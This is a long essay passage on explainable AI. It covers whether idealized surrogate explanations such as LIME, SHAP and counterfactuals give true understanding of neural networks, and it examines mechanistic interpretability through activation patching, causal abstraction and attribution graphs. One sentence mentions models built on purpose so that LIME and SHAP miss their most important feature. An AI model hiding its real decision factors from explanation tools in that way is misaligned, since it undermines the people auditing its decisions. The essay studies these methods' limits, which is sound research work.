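A surrogate model can match every decision a network makes and still be false about how the network reaches them. Some philosophers think this may not matter, because scientists often learn about the world from models they know to be false. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. If idealized models help us understand gases and animals, they may also help us understand networks.

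This suggestion is about the understanding a person has, so it doesn't contradict the factivity condition, which applies to the explanations a person states. Most philosophers agree that, in simple cases, understanding why something happened requires the truth. Páez mentions Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who doesn't understand why his house burned down because he blames vandals when the real cause was faulty wiring. But Páez thinks the requirement becomes doubtful once people rely on theories and models. If an engineer uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed, it would be odd to conclude that she cannot understand the collapse just because the theory is strictly false.

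### A false assumption about gases

Philosophers usually argue about this with the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. Here P is a gas's pressure, V its volume, T its temperature, N the number of particles in it, and k a constant. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go through a standard way to derive the law. It starts from a sum over all the states the gas could be in, where E is the energy of each state:

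Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

Physicists then assume that the particles never interact. This makes the range of states open to each particle proportional to the volume, so Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ for some function f of the temperature. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume, so it equals NkT/V. Multiplying by V gives the law.

Real gas particles do interact. Without the false assumption, physicists get a longer equation:

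PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of particles, the term with C for groups of three, and so on. In a thin, hot gas, V is so large that these corrections almost vanish and the simple law is very nearly right. In a highly compressed gas, the corrections can be large, and the simple law gives wrong answers.

### What the false assumption contributes

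Catherine Elgin holds that falsehoods can be a lasting part of our understanding, and calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods". On her view, a model can draw attention to a feature it shares with what it represents, much as a worked example in a logic textbook draws attention to a rule. A model is "true enough" for a given purpose if its errors are small, irrelevant, or confined to cases we don't care about.

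Angela Potochnik also rejects the requirement of truth. She thinks the world is so complicated that scientists can often pick out one causal pattern only by misdescribing the others. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) uses her example of vampire bats, which share blood with bats that failed to feed that night. Biologists explain this with a repeated game between two players, each of whom does better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are false, and population size and mode of reproduction both affect how real bats evolve. Potochnik thinks that including these influences would hide the advantage of returning favours.

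Michael Strevens thinks a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome, or "explanatory irrelevancies", a phrase quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. On his view, when physicists falsely assume that the particles in a thin, hot gas don't interact, they are telling competent readers something true, that interactions hardly affect the gas's pressure.

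Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the falsehood is only a convenience. It makes the calculation easier and makes it more obvious that interactions are irrelevant, but the longer equation leads to the same conclusion without the falsehood. The simple version is also right only because it agrees with the longer one. If the corrections had stayed large, we would have wrongly dismissed something important as irrelevant by making the same assumption.

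They also deny that a falsehood has any value as evidence or reasoning just because it leads someone to a truth. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The story helps these people, but nobody would call it part of an understanding of gases.

According to Oh, Insa Lawler similarly holds that simplifications help us reach understanding but are not part of it. Other philosophers require only the central claims to be true. Doyle, Egan and colleagues call the gas law arguably the main point of contention in the debate, and complain that confusions about the physics have harmed the debate.

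These philosophers agree about the gas law more than one would expect from their labels. All of them can accept that interactions between molecules make almost no difference in a thin, hot gas, and that the model would mislead us if they made a large one. They disagree about whether the false assumption contributes anything to our knowing this. The bats are a harder case because that model misdescribes things that do matter. Even so, returning favours must really benefit the bats for the model to explain why they share blood.

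One objection to Strevens, and to Sullivan and Khalifa, is that scientists can't always separate a model's true parts from its harmless falsehoods. *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* argues that many of our best scientific models can't be divided this way. Surrogates seem to be a good example. The one we fitted to network A gives 0.25 for a home. We can't keep that number as the true part and discard the weighted sum as the false part, because the number came from fitting that sum. We can still check a particular conclusion drawn from the surrogate, such as "she would have been approved without the guarantor", against the network.

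### The rationalization objection

In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues wrote that post-hoc explanations of black boxes are "fool's gold". The reasons they give need not be the ones behind the prediction, so people come away with a false impression of understanding, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and restates it as an argument:

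1. These explanations are models that compute a different function from the black box.
2. They do not always give the same output as the black box.
3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore these explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises, which are true of most surrogates. He rejects the third because the ideal gas law has both faults, yet students still learn something about gases from it.

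Fleisher's argument relies on a definition of understanding drawn mainly from Potochnik. A person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the information it contains about the relevant causal patterns. He offers this as one way of understanding something and leaves open whether there are others. He argues that LIME's surrogates do three things that good idealizations do.

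LIME surrogates simplify the network so much that a person could calculate their output with pen and paper. Fleisher admits that this is weak evidence, since anyone can invent a simple falsehood. Sullivan and Khalifa distinguish understanding a model's content, which they call legibility, from understanding the thing the model is about, and point out that many crackpot theories are legible. Someone who follows every step of a surrogate might therefore still know little about the network.

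LIME's surrogates also indicate what makes no difference. When LIME greys out most of a photograph, it treats those regions as having no influence. They usually do have some influence on the network's calculations, but the surrogate can still correctly indicate that they didn't matter to the result. Fleisher mentions a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background, so the animals themselves made little difference.

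Finally, they isolate one causal pattern. LIME mostly uses inputs close to the original, so it may give no weight to a feature that would matter only if it changed a lot. Fleisher thinks this is often what people want. Someone refused a loan may find it more useful to hear that a slightly higher income would help than that she would need to drastically change the size and number of her existing loans.

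The last two functions can conflict. On Strevens's account, scientists set a factor to zero because it doesn't matter, while Potochnik allows them to do so even when it does. A rejected applicant who sees a zero next to "existing loans" therefore can't tell whether her debts affected the decision, and she may be badly wrong if she assumes they didn't.

Fleisher considers the worry that we can't tell whether a surrogate's description of a network is true. He replies that we are in much the same position with bats or the climate, which we also study through imperfect models, and that we should judge surrogates by the same standards, such as whether they predict well. We are better off with a network, because we can run it on altered inputs as often as we like. He concedes that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present, and claims only that nothing rules them out in principle,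 which seems right.

### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan replies that Fleisher has shown only that LIME aims at idealization, not that it succeeds. Some idealizations fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that ignored nitrogen from roads beyond five kilometres but tracked nitrogen from farms much further. The cutoff saved computing time, but it made farms appear responsible for too much of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. This idealization failed because it distorted something that affected the answer, which the gas law does not do when the gas is thin and hot.

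In her framework, Sullivan asks what an explanation is for, what kind of idealization it uses, what rules would show that the idealization works, and what users take it to mean. Her main test borrows Strevens's standard that an explanation may distort only what makes no difference. She suggests three rules that could make this precise. Let f be the network and e the surrogate.

- **Map:** f(x) = e(x) for every input x.
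- **Elimination:** f(X − Y) = f(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, where X is the full input and X − Y is what remains after removing Y.
- **Prob:** the probability that a chosen rule holds for an input is greater than some threshold t.

Our loan applicant with all three features, (1,1,1), shows how the rules differ. Removing a feature means changing its answer from yes to no. Suppose an explanation treats only the guarantor, c, as irrelevant. Without the guarantor, the applicant still has an income and a home, so the bank still approves her and the explanation passes elimination. Now suppose an explanation treats both the home and the guarantor as irrelevant. The bank still approves her if only one is removed but refuses her if both are, so this explanation fails, though testing one feature at a time would miss the failure.

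LIME usually limits how many features a surrogate may use, and this can produce both explanations. The table shows the best surrogates with three features, two and one, fitted to all eight kinds of applicant with equal weight. Each approves anyone who scores above 0.5. (In the second row, c would have done as well as b.)

| Surrogate | Treated as irrelevant | Decisions that match the network's | Elimination for (1,1,1) |
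|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.25c | nothing | 8 of 8 | passes trivially |
| −0.125 + 0.75a + 0.25b | c | 7 of 8 | passes |
| 0.75a | b and c | 7 of 8 | fails |

The two shorter surrogates make the same decisions. Both approve everyone with an income, so both are wrong only about Vera. They therefore have the same fidelity, even though only one of their accounts of what our applicant could have done without is true. This supports Sullivan's view that elimination captures something missing from that map, namely which features the explanation treats as irrelevant.

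The second row is also a small counterexample to the third premise of the rationalization objection. The surrogate in that row computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives a different output. But someone who learns from the surrogate that an income and a home were enough for this applicant has learned something true about why the bank approved her.

Both shorter surrogates also satisfy prob applied to map with a threshold of 0.8, since they are right in seven-eighths of the cases. A developer looking for faults might be content with that, but Vera would not. Sullivan similarly thinks the rule may suit debugging, but that many users want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

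### Elimination and other removal tests

When features are yes/no answers, elimination is closely related to the sufficient reasons discussed earlier. If removing a feature means switching its answer, then removing every subset of the "irrelevant" features covers every way of filling them in. An explanation passes only if the remaining features guarantee the decision. Sullivan writes that she knows of no experimental test that captures elimination, but for small networks the solvers' proofs capture it, since they cover all the subsets at once.

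Whether an explanation passes can depend on what "removing" a feature means. Suppose it means setting the answer to no, whatever it was before. Tomas owns a home but has no income or guarantor, and the bank would still refuse him after we removed all three features. An explanation on which all three are irrelevant would then pass. If removing a feature means switching the answer, his lack of an income is relevant, because the bank would have approved him with one.

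Researchers who evaluate explanations also use quicker tests. In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two for text classifiers. One keeps only the words that an explanation picks out, the other deletes only those words, and both measure how far the model's confidence falls. The first resembles elimination, but it removes all the supposedly irrelevant words at once, without trying smaller groups.

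The quick test and elimination can give different results. Suppose the bank also lends to people with a guarantor but no income or home, and an explanation attributes the approval of our applicant, who has all three, to her guarantor alone. If we remove her income and home together, she qualifies under the new exception and the bank still approves her, so the explanation passes the quick test. If we remove only her income, the bank refuses her, so the explanation fails elimination.

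Removal can also create inputs unlike anything the network was trained on, such as photographs full of grey squares, so the output may change because the picture is strange and not because the hidden part mattered. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2019 by removing the pixels that a method ranked highest and then training a new network on the altered images. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but the results describe the new networks, while elimination is about the network that made the decision.

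### Sullivan's verdicts

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP do not satisfy map. In a 2019 comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Whether they satisfy the probabilistic version of map depends on the threshold, and she doubts that even 0.8 is high enough to show what caused a decision. She thinks neither method can reliably satisfy elimination, because researchers have built models designed so that both methods miss the most important feature.

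The evidence for the last verdict is weaker. A few deliberately deceptive models show that the methods can fail, but not how often they fail on ordinary models. Since elimination applies to one decision at a time, a LIME explanation may pass for one applicant and fail for another. Map also seems an odd test for LIME, which is meant to approximate a network only near one input.

Sullivan's criticism of counterfactual explanations is different, since their defenders can say that each one is true of the network. She replies that someone still has to choose which counterfactual to give, and that the choice depends on its purpose. Suppose a bank's network refuses a woman a loan mainly because of her race, but would still have approved her if she had paid off a debt. She can't change her race, so advice on how to get a loan will mention the debt. The bank then tells her something true but hides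 the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan thinks this can be acceptable if the bank clearly presents the statement as advice and not as an explanation of its decision.

One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several methods together. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds with contradictory assumptions because each is better for some purposes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals might similarly make up for each other's gaps, and a model designed to fool one may not fool them all. But Sullivan admits that nobody has a rule for combining explanations that conflict, and that too many explanations can confuse people. True answers to different questions would be fairly easy to combine, but if explanations contradict each other about the same question, at least one is false, and adding more will not show which.

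### Understanding as successful use

More radically, Páez proposes that we stop asking for explanations of opaque networks and ask instead whether people understand them. He treats understanding as an ability. People who understand a system can work out what would happen if something were different, and they can fix, improve or exploit the system. We can therefore test understanding by watching what people do.

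He thinks surrogates of a whole network, such as small decision trees or lists of rules, are the best way to give people this ability. A tree for our bank would check first for income, then for a home, and then for a guarantor. A customer could follow the other branches to see what would have happened if their circumstances had been different. Páez compares such models to a subway map, which distorts distances and tunnel routes but must show the stations and connections correctly. Páez wrote in 2019 that the map has to be "sufficiently accurate without being too accurate".

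One of his examples doesn't quite fit. He cites short lists of rules for predicting strokes, which did about as well as some more complicated methods trained on the same data. Because researchers trained the lists directly on the patients' data, the example supports Rudin's point that a simple model can sometimes do the job of an opaque one, but it doesn't show that a simple model can help people understand an opaque one.

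Páez is less impressed by explanations of single decisions. He says that a counterfactual shows how to change an output without explaining why it changes, and that a saliency map shows which features were relevant without explaining why. He also complains that researchers seldom check whether these explanations help anyone. A 2021 survey found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a study with users.

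The studies he cites are discouraging. In 2020 Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people saliency maps for an image classifier and asked them to predict its output for new images. The maps gave "very limited help". In 2021 Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. By Páez's account, people who saw only counterfactuals did no better at either task than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice. A 2009 study found that rules taken from a decision tree improved understanding and trust more than counterfactuals did.

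Later work suggests that the results depend heavily on the task. In 2022 Julien Colin and colleagues tested 1,150 people and found that the usefulness of saliency maps varied widely across three tasks: detecting a biased classifier, learning how a classifier does something that untrained people can't, and understanding a classifier's mistakes.

Páez also mentions studies of which simple models people find easiest to use. In a 2011 study, 51 graduate business students solved credit-scoring problems faster and more accurately with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. He considers this of limited use because the models were very simple and the participants were few and similar to one another. The students also only had to use the tables, so the study measured what Sullivan and Khalifa call legibility. It did not test whether a legible table would help anyone understand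 a network.

Predicting a network's outputs well doesn't prove that someone understands it. The clerk who forecasts refusals from postcodes might wrongly expect the bank to approve Vera if she moved. Researchers could expose this mistake by asking him what would happen to the same applicant if one detail changed, but testing him on a new set of ordinary applicants might not reveal it.

### Whether successful use requires truth

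Páez takes the idea of testing understanding through "what if" questions partly from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, but they think that understanding has to be factive and that wrong answers show a lack of understanding. Páez objects that we often can't verify what would have happened in different circumstances, so we have to rely on theories that may be false.

This worry is reasonable for economies or the climate, but it matters little for a trained network, because an engineer can change the input and see what the network does. The table for our loan networks already gives the decision for every other applicant. If a surrogate predicts that our applicant would still have been approved without her home and her guarantor, we can check the table and find that the prediction is wrong. Someone who relied on that surrogate would fail Páez's own test on that question.

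Páez might reply that understanding comes in degrees, so nobody has to answer every question correctly. That is surely true, but how much someone understands seems to depend on how many questions they can answer correctly, and which ones. His account therefore allows the surrogate to be false but requires many of the conclusions people draw from it to be true.

He argues similarly about the engineer and the bridge. Newton's physics is false about objects moving near the speed of light, but the engineer's explanation might be that a certain beam could not carry the load. If the beam was strong enough and a foundation failed, she would not understand the collapse, however useful her theory was elsewhere.

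### Truth within stated limits

Oh defends post-hoc methods using a standard he calls bounded factivity, meaning truth within limits and simplifications that the explainer openly acknowledges. An explanation should state where it applies, make testable predictions, and be revised if those predictions fail.

His main example is a 2024 study in which Lukas Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue. Explanation methods suggested that the best network relied on nerve tissue and two less-studied kinds of hormone-producing cell, rather than on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually blame. The methods also highlighted fat cells. The team then measured the tissue directly and, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass, found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

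Oh presents this as a success for imperfect explanations, and they did succeed as a way of finding hypotheses. But the measurements support the claim about fat cells whether or not the explanation methods described the network correctly. A false account of the network could have led the researchers to look in the same place. The study is therefore little evidence that the explanations gave anyone a true understanding of the network, though that was not Oh's main concern.

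For networks, the most useful part of his proposal is the requirement to state limits. "The bank approves everyone with an income" is false, but it becomes true if we add "except people with neither a home nor a guarantor". The qualified rule satisfies the ordinary factivity condition, although it is no simpler than the bank's full rule. Restricting the rule to a narrower group can keep it short, as in "among homeowners, the bank approves exactly those with an income".

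The limits are hard to find. For the bank, we compared the surrogate with the network on all eight inputs, but nobody can check every possible photograph. Oh acknowledges that he has not turned bounded factivity into measurable criteria, and asks what would count as sufficient limits in scientific practice. Until someone answers that, a vague warning that an explanation is only approximate doesn't help much. Vera could be given such a warning with the surrogate that approves her and still not know that she is the exception.

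### What still has to be true

These accounts mostly require certain claims that people draw from the model to be true, rather than the model itself. Strevens requires the distorted details to be actually irrelevant, and Sullivan's elimination rule tests for that irrelevance by experiment. Even Elgin, who goes furthest in accepting falsehoods, thinks a model is true enough only if we don't go wrong in taking the real thing to have the features the model highlights.

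Fleisher says this explicitly when he discusses what institutions owe people. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, he writes, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision". Otherwise the bank has not respected her right to an explanation. A surrogate may help the bank find the reason, but the reason it gives her has to be true.

So a false model can give real understanding of a network, at least on questions where its answers are true. The three-feature surrogate gives the right decision for every applicant, so a loan officer could use it to work out what the bank would have decided if any applicant's details had been different. She might also believe, wrongly, that the network adds a quarter of a point for every home. If an engineer asked her what setting the hidden unit h1 to 0 halfway through the calculation would do, she would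 have to look inside the network, because the surrogate has no hidden units.

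## Can examining a network's internal parts reveal the actual causes of its output?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a trained network and work out what each one computes. They do this by recording and altering activations, the numbers that the network's units produce.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that methods such as LIME and counterfactuals cannot show how a network works as a whole, however many single outputs we apply them to. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heat map could correctly show that the label mattered most, but it wouldn't explain why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked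 inside CLIP found units that respond both to pictures and to written words, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) recommends the methods biologists use to discover mechanisms. Biologists break a behaviour into smaller tasks, find the part that performs each task, and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check their account. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did all of this in 2021 with units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They followed the connections back to the input and concluded that early layers detect simple edges and stripes, and later layers combine these into lines and then curves. The circuit has more than 50,000 weights and biases, but they describe it in a few sentences. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description, and its curve units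 responded to test images much as the trained ones did.

Rebuilding a mechanism shows that the described steps are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the original network takes those steps. An engineer who rebuilt network A from a description of network B would still get every loan decision right. The better evidence about InceptionV1 is that the researchers read the connections from the network's own weights.

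If their account is correct, it meets the factivity condition in a way most surrogates can't. The curve units exist and helped produce the output, whereas the surrogate we fitted to network A adds 0.25 for a home, a number that A doesn't contain. Still, a description a few sentences long is also a simpler model of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations of networks in general as surrogates used to answer a chosen set of causal questions. On this view, a mechanistic explanation differs from LIME's in the questions it must answer correctly, which include some about the network's internal parts.

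### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the neural network but not the software around it. A chatbot, for example, contains a language model that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure that picks one. A model-level explanation covers only the probabilities.

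An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. As a counterexample, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe someone who says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but the aether doesn't exist. Craver used "ontic" for the causes themselves, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it for statements about them.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a falsifiable explanation as one that makes predictions someone can test.

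These conditions exclude most of the methods considered so far. The surrogate's 0.25 is not ontic, and a Shapley value does not describe any steps. But none of the four conditions requires an explanation to be true. For example, the claim that h1 in network A counts the applicant's incomes and passes the count to the output unit meets all four conditions. It is about the network, refers to a real unit, describes a causal step and is easy to test. But it is false, because h1 depends only on the home and the guarantor.

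The truth of these explanations depends on their explanatory faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the goal of this research. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts for each layer match the network's activations on a stated range of inputs. Someone therefore has to decide how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A researcher who wants to guarantee that a system is safe may need a much closer match than one who wants to adjust its behaviour roughly.

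### Swapping activations between Vera and Tomas

The standard test of such an explanation is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations of some hidden units with the values they take for another input, the source. The rest of the calculation continues as usual. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls this a source-to-base intervention, and many researchers call it activation patching.

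One hypothesis is that the bank's network first computes whether the applicant has a home or a guarantor, and then approves the loan if she also has an income. Let d be 1 if she has at least one of the first two and 0 otherwise. Our base input is Vera, (1,0,0), and our source is Tomas, (0,1,0). The bank refuses both. But d is 1 for Tomas, and Vera has the income he lacks, so if the hypothesis is correct, copying his value of d into her calculation should get her approved.

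| Network | Hidden units for Vera | Hidden units for Tomas | Vera's output with Tomas's hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h1 = 0, h2 = 0 | h1 = 1, h2 = 0 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 1, approve |
| B | g1 = g2 = g3 = 0 | g1 = g2 = g3 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, refuse |

Network A approves her, as the hypothesis predicts. Network B still refuses her, whichever hidden units we copy, because the copied values are the same as those already there. The experiment therefore distinguishes two networks that make the same decision on every loan application.

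The experiment also provides evidence about what the hidden units represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and someone can make the pattern misrepresent the property. In network A, the quantity h1 − h2 meets all three conditions. It is 1 exactly when the applicant has a home or a guarantor, the output depends on it, and after the swap the network treated Vera as though she had one of them.

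A single pair of applicants is a weak test, but eight bases and eight sources give only 64 pairs, so we can try them all. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network does what the hypothesis predicts. It is 64 out of 64 for Network A when we copy h1 and h2, and 40 out of 64 for Network B when we copy all three of its hidden units.

If we leave B alone and copy nothing, the network gets 52 right, or 81%, because for most pairs the hypothesis predicts the same decision with or without the swap. A score of 81% may therefore mean that a researcher has found nothing, so we need to know what the network would have scored without any intervention.

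The choice of pairs also matters. If every base and source is an applicant with an income, network B passes all 16 tests of a false hypothesis about it. Its hidden units combine income with the other answers, which we can detect only if the base and the source differ in income.

### Causal abstraction

When a hypothesised algorithm correctly predicts the effects of all the relevant interventions, researchers call it a causal abstraction of the network. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. For each intervention i on the network, a rule ω picks out the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and a rule τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The requirement is

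τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where "Run" means all the values that result from the calculation. We must get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or intervene on the algorithm directly.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that the two models can satisfy this equation, and so agree exactly under corresponding interventions, without our knowing where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of units and a rule for reading its value from them. In network A, the units for d are h1 and h2, and its value is h1 − h2.

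The requirement is hard to meet even for a network as small as B. The obvious description of B is that it checks for an income and a home, checks for an income and a guarantor, and approves anyone who passes either check. The unit g1 seems to do the first check and g2 the second. For all eight applicants, both units and the output have the values this description predicts.

A researcher can now copy Vera's g1 value, 0, into the run for the applicant with three yeses. According to the description, the bank will still approve the applicant, because she still passes the second check. But B computes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and refuses her. The description left out g3, which subtracts a point from anyone with three yeses, even when g1 has not added the extra point. A researcher who had only watched the network run would probably have accepted the description.

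### An algorithm for adding on a clock

This research's best-known success on a small network is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues. They studied a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, that had learned to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113.

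The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. For a few frequencies w, it represents an input x by cos(wx) and sin(wx). It then combines the two inputs, x and y, using identities from school trigonometry such as

cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy).

Finally, it gives each possible answer z a score that depends on cos(w(x + y − z)). At the correct answer, this cosine is 1, its maximum, for every frequency w, so the correct answer gets the highest total. The weights fitted this account closely. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the frequencies they had identified, but not when they removed the others.

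Nobody had programmed this method or could have inferred it from the network's answers, since every correct method of adding gives the same answers. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks of a slightly different design can learn another method for the same sums. So trained networks can differ in the same way as our hand-made networks A and B.

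An algorithm's variables are harder to find in a large network because each one may be spread over many units. Researchers usually deal with this by treating a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how they then rotate the axes, swap the values along some of the new ones between source and base, and rotate back before the calculation continues. A program searches for the rotation that makes the network's responses fit the hypothesis best, without changing the network's weights.

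*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses these ideas to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, which repeat in a fixed order, like the months of the year. It concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition. This is surprising because the clock method seems well suited to such questions. Either method would give the right month, so the evidence had to come from inside the model.

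### Attribution graphs

Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor building blocks for an explanation. Rabiza describes an earlier study in which researchers at Anthropic split the activity of 512 units into more than 4,000 "features", each a combination of units that responded to one kind of text, such as Hebrew or DNA sequences. A person who rated features and units without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. But even an easily interpreted feature can be given a label that misdescribes what the network does with it.

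In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which uses features to trace how a language model produces a particular answer. They first build a replacement model by training a second set of features to replace the model's ordinary units, while keeping the original attention layers, which move information between words. They can then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

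The replacement model is a surrogate, though a very detailed one. It chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time. To correct this for a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the features' output and the original's. They also hold fixed the attention patterns from the original's run on that prompt. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but because the researchers built it to do so, the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Nobody knows what the error terms stand for, and a graph in which they contribute a lot leaves much of the answer unexplained. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to some words rather than others.

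In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with ones for California in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence than the graph that the model's answer depended on an intermediate step about Texas, because it comes from an intervention on the model they were trying to explain. It doesn't show that this was the only route to the answer.

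Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. Since the researchers chose the prompts, we can't infer that the method would work for a quarter of the prompts people give chatbots. Still, a graph that identifies a step the model actually took in producing an answer gives a true explanation of part of that answer.

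Rabiza questions how far such methods will scale. The study with 4,000 features used a network with one layer, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights and biases. In a large network, what each part does may depend so heavily on the others that we can't describe the parts separately. Rabiza suggests that researchers may have to settle for explaining small, local mechanisms, as neuroscientists often do.

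### When the map does the work

A more basic objection is that a hypothesis can pass every interchange test and still be false. Philosophers have long known of a similar problem with computers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recounts that, on early theories, a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that the steps match. Critics argued that this condition was far too easy to meet. Causal abstraction was meant to be stricter, since the map must also get the effects of interventions right.

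Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the definition of causal abstraction is not strict enough. A rotation is a simple way to map activations onto an algorithm's variables, but the definition allows much more complicated maps. If any reversible map is allowed, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that some setting of each layer's activations would produce any given output. The theorem also assumes countably many inputs and a network with enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

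For example, suppose the first layer of a loan network only stores the applicant's three answers, and the next layer computes the decision from them. A complicated map could calculate from the stored answers whether the applicant has a home or a guarantor, and label the result as the network's variable d. After a swap, the map could select stored answers that lead to the decision the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis would then pass every test, even though the map did the calculation that the hypothesis attributes to the first layer.

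The theorem doesn't apply to network B, because B's hidden units are all 0 for every applicant it refuses. No map, however complicated, could recover from those zeros whether Tomas has a home, so the hypothesis about d fails. Large networks generally lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all the information in their input, if we ignore rounding.

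They also ran experiments on the Pythia family of language models. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to". The algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then picks the right one. With a complicated enough map, it perfectly fitted models of any size that still had random weights. These models could not do the task at all, so the algorithm is a false description of how they chose a name.

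Simpler maps were more discriminating. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, rotations and similar linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training was complete, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues reply that this rule would miss some true explanations, because there is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways. They see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

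Sutter and colleagues add that their proof shows only that a suitable map exists. Finding it could require perfect knowledge of the network, and the map might not work on new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* similarly argues that generalisation and prediction offer the best way to approach questions about which maps to allow. This is of limited help, because Sutter and colleagues got the perfect scores on random models with examples they had not used to find the map.

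*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the network with a randomised copy, which is a more useful safeguard because a perfect score means little if the copy gets one too. It also helps if the map is simple enough to inspect. For example, subtracting h2 from h1 clearly could not perform network A's computation by itself.

Even a simple map can mislead. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may activate a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. The researcher would then be right about what happens after the intervention but wrong about how the network produces its usual output. *Parasite Features* also addresses causal abstraction through spurious pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov in 2024 that such explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer,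 but a factive explanation of the network's usual output must identify the pathway it actually used.

### One network, thousands of circuits

Even if we allow only simple maps, several explanations may pass the same tests, which raises the problem of identifiability again. The problem was harmless for weights, because anyone with the file can read them. But the file doesn't describe the network's algorithm, so researchers have to infer it.

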